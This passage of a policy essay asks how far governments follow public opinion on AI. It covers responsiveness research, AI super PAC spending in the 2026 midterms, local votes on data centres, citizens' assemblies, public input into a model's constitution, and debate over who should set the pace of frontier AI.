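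Patrick Schena, writing in Fortune, warns that such a fund would involve many hard choices (*16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, 2026). Sanders cites Norway's fund as an example, but its choices differ from his. It invests outside Norway, spreads its money across thousands of companies and may not hold more than 10 percent of the votes in any of them. This protects Norwegians from the failure of a single industry and keeps politicians out of company decisions. Sanders's fund would do the opposite, because it is meant to give the public influence over one industry.

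### Payments that politicians can cut

People who rely on a public dividend risk having it cut, as happened in Alaska. Alaskans collectively own a fund of more than $89 billion. The state constitution protects the fund but not the dividend, which politicians set each year. In 2016, during a budget crisis, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and residents received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,000. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year.

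A basic income that Congress had to renew annually would be equally exposed. Individual accounts are harder to take back, which is a good reason to include them even though they grow slowly. For larger payments, a law could set the amount by formula and require long notice before any reduction, so that people who depend on the money have time to organise against the cut.

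## Whether governments follow public opinion on AI

Organising against a cut works only if politicians listen. Political scientists call this *democratic responsiveness*, the degree to which public policy moves with what citizens want. Polls since 2023 have found that most Americans want tighter control of AI, but Congress has passed no law on frontier models. This does not prove that public opinion has no effect, because most proposed changes in American policy fail, including most of those that four fifths of the public support.

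### Matching, moving and explaining

A government can respond to the public in three ways:

- *Matching.* Policy is what the majority wants at the time.
- *Moving.* Policy changes when opinion changes, and in the same direction.
- *Explaining.* Officials give public reasons for their choices, and voters can remove them if the reasons are bad.

A government can do one of these without the others. If 60 percent of voters support a ban that has been in force for decades, policy matches opinion. But if the ban would stay in force at 30 percent support, policy does not move with opinion. The political scientist Peter Enns uses a standard formula for the difference. In simplified form, Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, writes it as

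policy = α + β × public support

Here β measures how much policy changes with public support, and α reflects how far other factors push policy above or below what the public wants. Most research on responsiveness tries to estimate β.

### Whose opinions count

In the best-known study, *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page took 1,779 policy changes that national surveys had asked about between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. They estimated support among Americans in the middle of the income range and among the affluent, at the 90th percentile, and counted the powerful interest groups on each side.

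The preferences of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups each predicted policy when considered alone. In a model that included all three, the coefficient was 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and only 0.03 for average citizens. When support among the affluent rose from 20 to 80 percent, the chance that a policy was adopted rose from 18 to 45 percent. The chance stayed at about 30 percent regardless of how many average citizens supported the policy.

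Average citizens still often got what they wanted, because they and the affluent usually agreed. Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, argues that getting what they wanted this way is no substitute for influence. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, replies that the practical stakes were small, because only about 20 policies would have turned out differently between 1981 and 2004 if middle-income people had done as well as the affluent on the proposals in dispute.

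Bashir (2015) looked at the 185 proposals in the data on which middle-income and affluent Americans took opposite sides. Middle-income Americans got their way 47 percent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the affluent nearly always win. But this doesn't prove that middle-income Americans had influence, because they were more likely than the affluent to oppose change, and most proposed changes fail anyway.

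Bashir also simulated a world in which average citizens had substantial influence, and found that Gilens and Page's method missed that influence in more than a fifth of trials. Gilens objected that the simulation had discarded about 95 percent of its artificial datasets and kept only those in which average citizens looked unusually weak. Without that step and a second error, the method missed their influence less than 1 percent of the time. Gilens has the stronger argument here, but the 47 percent figure does not depend on the simulation.

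Enns makes a more damaging criticism. In earlier work, Gilens had looked only at proposals on which the income groups' support differed by more than 10 points. An invented example with four proposals shows how this can mislead:

| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 30% |
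| D | 60% | 40% | 40% |

As support for a policy among the poor rises from 20 to 60 percent, its average chance of adoption stays at 40 percent. As support among the rich rises by the same amount, the chance rises from 30 to 50 percent. Politicians seem to respond to the rich but not to the poor.

But the same numbers would appear if politicians gave the rich and the poor equal weight and the proposals that the rich preferred (A and B) had a 10-point advantage for an unrelated reason, such as lower cost. Within each pair, more support from the poor goes with a higher chance of adoption. Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern that holds within each group disappears or reverses in the combined data.

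Enns concludes that one cannot tell from the data which income group politicians follow, because support among middle-income and affluent people is almost perfectly correlated (0.94). He therefore treats the public as a whole. The coefficient is then 3.11 for the public and 2.37 for business groups, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures come from a different kind of model, so they are not comparable with the 0.03 and 0.76 above.

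None of this research measures the influence of billionaires. A family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the combined income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who questions Enns in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated”* (2026), finds it hard to imagine that influence doesn't rise steeply between the 90th percentile and the very top, and Enns agrees. The omission of billionaires is a serious gap for AI policy because some of the people with the most at stake are extremely rich.

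One simple result from the 2014 study still holds despite the dispute. Even when 80 percent of the public wanted a change, the government adopted it within four years only about 43 percent of the time. Strong support from both the affluent and interest groups raised that to only about 56 percent.

### How AI policy does on each test

Polls have found majority support for regulating AI since 2023, but the United States still has no binding national safety standards for frontier models. This gap is ordinary by Gilens and Page's figures, in which most popular proposals had not become law after that much time.

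The same resistance to change has sometimes helped the majority. Public Citizen, a campaign group that favours strict rules, collected polls in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). In one from November 2025, 57 percent opposed using a defence bill to override state AI laws and 19 percent supported it. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. State policy is also closer to what the public wants, because California and New York have passed disclosure laws.

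Policy has only sometimes moved with public opinion. YouGov found in September 2024 that 72 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry, up 15 points from a year earlier. Four months later, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Proposals in Congress became stricter in 2026, although public concern seems to have changed little after March. The break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic probably influenced those proposals more than public opinion did.

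The federal government has done worst at explaining its decisions, which is also where it could improve most easily. It would not need a new law to publish the standards it uses when it asks a company to hold back a model, but in November it was still refusing to release information on its testing framework. California set a better example. Governor Newsom published his reasons for vetoing SB 1047, so legislators could respond to them when they wrote SB 53.

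### Why Congress has not acted

The midterm elections of November 2026 gave politicians little reason to fear voters over AI. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports on a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican research firm. Only 1 percent of voters said AI drove their vote, fewer than chose any other option. But when the firm asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, people named AI companies and data centres along with health insurers and drug companies.

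A candidate who ignores a concern like this will lose few votes. The 1 percent figure may be too low, though, because voters angry about a data centre's effect on electricity prices might have chosen the cost of living instead. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win key races on their way to control of Congress. That is possible in close contests, but Democrats also won Senate seats in states as Republican as Kansas and Texas, which suggests a broad national swing with many causes.

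Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told Newsweek that voters felt the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control", and were not angry about any one thing AI was doing. If he is right, many voters have no particular AI law in mind, and a politician could respond with job protections or cheaper electricity without mentioning frontier models.

Campaign money is a popular explanation for the lack of a law. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, put $79 million of AI money into 68 congressional seats. But the industry was divided over regulation. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First,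 which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight in June, in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the nomination still did not go to an opponent of regulation.

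In November, Leading the Future spent more to support Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, than any other candidate in a competitive race. She lost to a Democrat who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." Public First had mixed results. It spent $960,000 on the primary campaign of an Alabama Republican who lost in November, but a Colorado congressman it opposed lost his seat, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

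White calculates that crypto and AI groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side of the twelve competitive races called by the following morning. These totals are weak evidence about AI money, since more than $64 million of the losing total was crypto spending on one Senate race in Ohio.

The groups' own success rates can mislead in the opposite direction. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026) shows how the crypto network Fairshake could claim to have won about 92 percent of its races. It won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats.

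Such money may influence politicians without changing an election result. A member of Congress who sees $8 million spent on a colleague's primary may decide to avoid AI legislation, and safe incumbents who receive donations have a reason to listen to the donors. But Leading the Future was founded in August 2025, so its spending can't explain why Congress had not passed a frontier AI law before then. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI groups changed tactics after a backlash from both parties, so the money now carries political risk as well.

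Lobbying is probably more effective than election spending because it targets details that few voters follow. In Gilens and Page's data, a proposal had a 16 percent chance of adoption when five interest groups strongly opposed it and none supported it, and a 47 percent chance when groups strongly favoured it. AI companies have also helped write the bills that would regulate them, as Anthropic's October draft shows.

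Rivalry with China gives officials a reason to resist a slowdown, but most voters seem unpersuaded. In a 2024 poll that Public Citizen cites, 75 percent of each party preferred a careful approach over moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first, though the question made the careful approach more appealing by mentioning terrorists. Rivalry is also a weak explanation for the lack of milder laws, such as a requirement to report incidents to the government, which would barely slow a company down.

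Divided institutions explain more. A federal bill needs a committee, both chambers, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, and opponents can stop it at any of these steps. When few voters care enough to punish delay, legislators have little reason to push a bill through, so low salience and divided institutions reinforce each other. California has the same kinds of institutions, but Democrats control all of them, and it passed a law within a year of a veto. The new Congress will test this explanation. If Democratic leaders do not bring a frontier AI bill to a vote, something other than the president's veto will have stopped it.

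### Votes on data centres

A ballot measure avoids the problem of salience because it asks voters about a single issue, so they don't have to weigh AI against inflation or health care. On 3 November, the side that wanted to limit data centres won 40 of 41 local contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Voters approved five complete bans and twelve partial ones. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal for extra reviews of certain developments.

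McCauley's *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (2026) reports that voters backed restrictions in 46 of the 47 measures decided in the year up to 13 November. Both Democratic and Republican areas voted for restrictions. These towns are not a random sample, since a measure usually reaches the ballot where opposition is already strong. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls in which large majorities of voters opposed a data centre in their community.

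Local votes on data centres give citizens policy that matches their views, but the method does not extend easily to frontier models. If a town refuses a data centre, the company can build it elsewhere. The United States has no national referendum, and in a yes-or-no vote on a long technical bill, voters would have to rely on the campaigns to explain it. Even a local ballot may not cover the question people care about. In Clarksville, Arkansas, the two measures scheduled for December concerned bonds to finance data centres, not whether to allow them.

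### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly gives a small group of people, chosen largely by lot, time to study a question. In the best-known success, Ireland's government brought together 99 citizens in 2016, selected to resemble the population in age, sex, class and region. Led by a Supreme Court judge, they spent five weekends on the country's constitutional ban on abortion. They heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides, discussed the evidence in small groups, and then voted in secret.

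In April 2017, 64 percent of the voting members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly wanted to allow abortion for any reason, usually with a time limit. Many politicians had expected something more cautious. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, and in May 2018, 66 percent of voters supported removing the ban in a referendum. The assembly showed politicians what people might accept after hearing the arguments. Parliament still made the law, but it had committed itself to responding to the assembly.

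Belgium convened a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, when it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty randomly selected people met over three weekends and produced recommendations on the EU's approach to AI. But negotiators had agreed the main terms of the AI Act the previous December, so the panel came too late to influence them.

An assembly on advanced AI could answer questions that polls have not asked, such as how much delay to a medical breakthrough people would accept for a given reduction in risk. Its fairness would depend on the choice of speakers, which is a particular problem when experts' estimates of the chance of extinction range from under 1 percent to over 10 percent. Letting researchers who disagree choose the speakers jointly would help. Legislators should also promise in advance to vote on the recommendations or explain why they will not.

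### Public input into a model's rules

Citizens can also help write the rules that shape a model's behaviour. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot. The sample was roughly representative in age, gender, income and region. On the online platform Polis, participants contributed 1,127 short statements and voted on one another's, casting 38,252 votes in total.

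The researchers removed duplicates, kept statements with broad support and rewrote them as a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses in training to criticise and revise its own answers. They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two documents shared about half their ideas, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The two models scored about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias.

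The experiment shows that public input need not make a model less capable, but it gave the public little power. Anthropic chose the question, and its researchers helped decide which statements to use. The company later added one principle, on disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models. Participants decided how a chatbot should answer but had no say in whether anyone should build a more powerful one. Even good principles would not prevent loss of control if training failed to make the model follow them.

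### What would count as "strong public buy-in"

The Statement on Superintelligence does not define the "strong public buy-in" that it requires before its prohibition can end. On the weakest reading, a favourable poll would be enough. But support for a pause depends heavily on the alternative that a pollster offers, so a company could presumably find a question that produced a majority for superintelligence too. Widespread use of chatbots does not show buy-in either, since people can find a product useful without wanting its successors to outperform all humans.

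Public opinion on advanced AI could still change. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, 17 percent of American adults thought nobody should ever develop "expert-level" AI, and another 40 percent wanted to halt it until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent wanted development as quickly as possible. Many in the 40 percent might accept superintelligence if scientists agreed it was safe. But their answers don't commit them to accepting it, because a safe system could still take their jobs or concentrate power.

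Consent means more when people know what they are agreeing to and have a real chance to refuse. For superintelligence, that would require a specific plan, published evidence on its risks, and a decision by people whom voters can remove. A legislative vote would meet the last condition, and a citizens' assembly beforehand could show how ordinary people judge the plan once they understand it. Many countries require more than a simple majority to amend their constitution because amendments are hard to undo. The case for a higher threshold is stronger for superintelligence, which might be impossible to undo, so a two-thirds vote would be a reasonable minimum.

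It is hard to decide who should vote on advanced AI. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, but an American company's mistake could kill everyone. No institution can hold a worldwide referendum, so the closest substitute is a treaty that many governments ratify, though some of those governments do not answer to their citizens.

Even if a large majority supported building superintelligence, some people would object. In medicine, a doctor needs each patient's consent, and other patients cannot outvote someone who refuses. Governments don't require everyone's consent for public risks such as dams and nuclear power stations, because a single objector could then block every project. Superintelligence resembles a dam in that nobody can opt out of its effects, but no dam has endangered all of humanity. The Statement would need to specify which standard applies before anyone could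 tell whether a developer had met it.

### The case against following the public

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, argues that governments often do harm by giving voters what they want. He begins his argument in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) with the fact that a single vote almost never decides an election. If a bad policy would cost a voter $10,000, and their vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the matter, the expected cost of voting for it is a tenth of a cent. People therefore have little reason to give up political beliefs that feel good but are false.

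Caplan argues that voters' mistakes lean in the same direction. Random mistakes would do little damage, because they would roughly cancel out and leave better-informed voters to decide. He compares how about 1,500 Americans and 250 economists answered the same questions in a 1996 survey. The public was more pessimistic about the economy than the economists, more hostile to markets and foreigners, and more inclined to treat saving labour as a loss. These gaps remained after he adjusted for differences such as income and education.

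In a 2014 post on the website Econlib, Caplan discussed Gilens and Page's study. He has welcomed evidence that politicians follow the rich more closely, because he thinks richer people understand economics better.

Some opinions about AI fit this theory. In a Pew survey published in 2025, 64 percent of the public but only 39 percent of AI experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. The public could be wrong about that, and a law that banned every labour-saving use of AI would make the country poorer.

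On regulation, however, the same survey found almost no gap between the public and experts. Like most of the public, 56 percent of the experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. The public's demand for safety rules therefore does not come from ignoring experts. The experts' agreement is more striking because many of them work for companies that would have to follow the rules.

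Caplan's argument also applies better to facts than to values. An economist may know more than a voter about how a tariff affects prices, but nobody has special knowledge of how large a risk of extinction is worth taking for a longer life. Jones's results show how much depends on that choice. Caplan would leave more decisions to markets, where people suffer the consequences of their own mistakes. But an AI company's mistake could mostly harm people who never bought its product, so markets do not solve the problem here.

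The public could sensibly decide what AI policy should achieve and leave specialists to work out how. Most voters can judge whether they want an outside check on AI companies, but few can say how many computing operations should trigger a test. Officials who follow the public's goals while rejecting a popular but ineffective measure should explain why.

### When company leaders decide

If elected governments do not decide how fast AI develops, companies will. Karpf, the critic who asked who should set the pace of frontier AI development, accepts that Amodei sincerely worries about the risks. But he argues that commercial ambition comes first and that its pressure weakens good intentions.

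Karpf mainly criticizes Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, but bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose large fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators earning a fifth of that would be tempted to apply for jobs at the company they were checking, while paying them the full salary would probably require funders with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

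The objection is strong against evaluators a company invites and can dismiss. It is weaker against Amodei's November plan, published two months after Karpf wrote, which would put evaluators inside companies by law. Government inspectors can also leave for better-paid jobs in the industry they inspect. But voters can remove the politicians who appoint a weak inspector, while they can't remove the head of an AI company.
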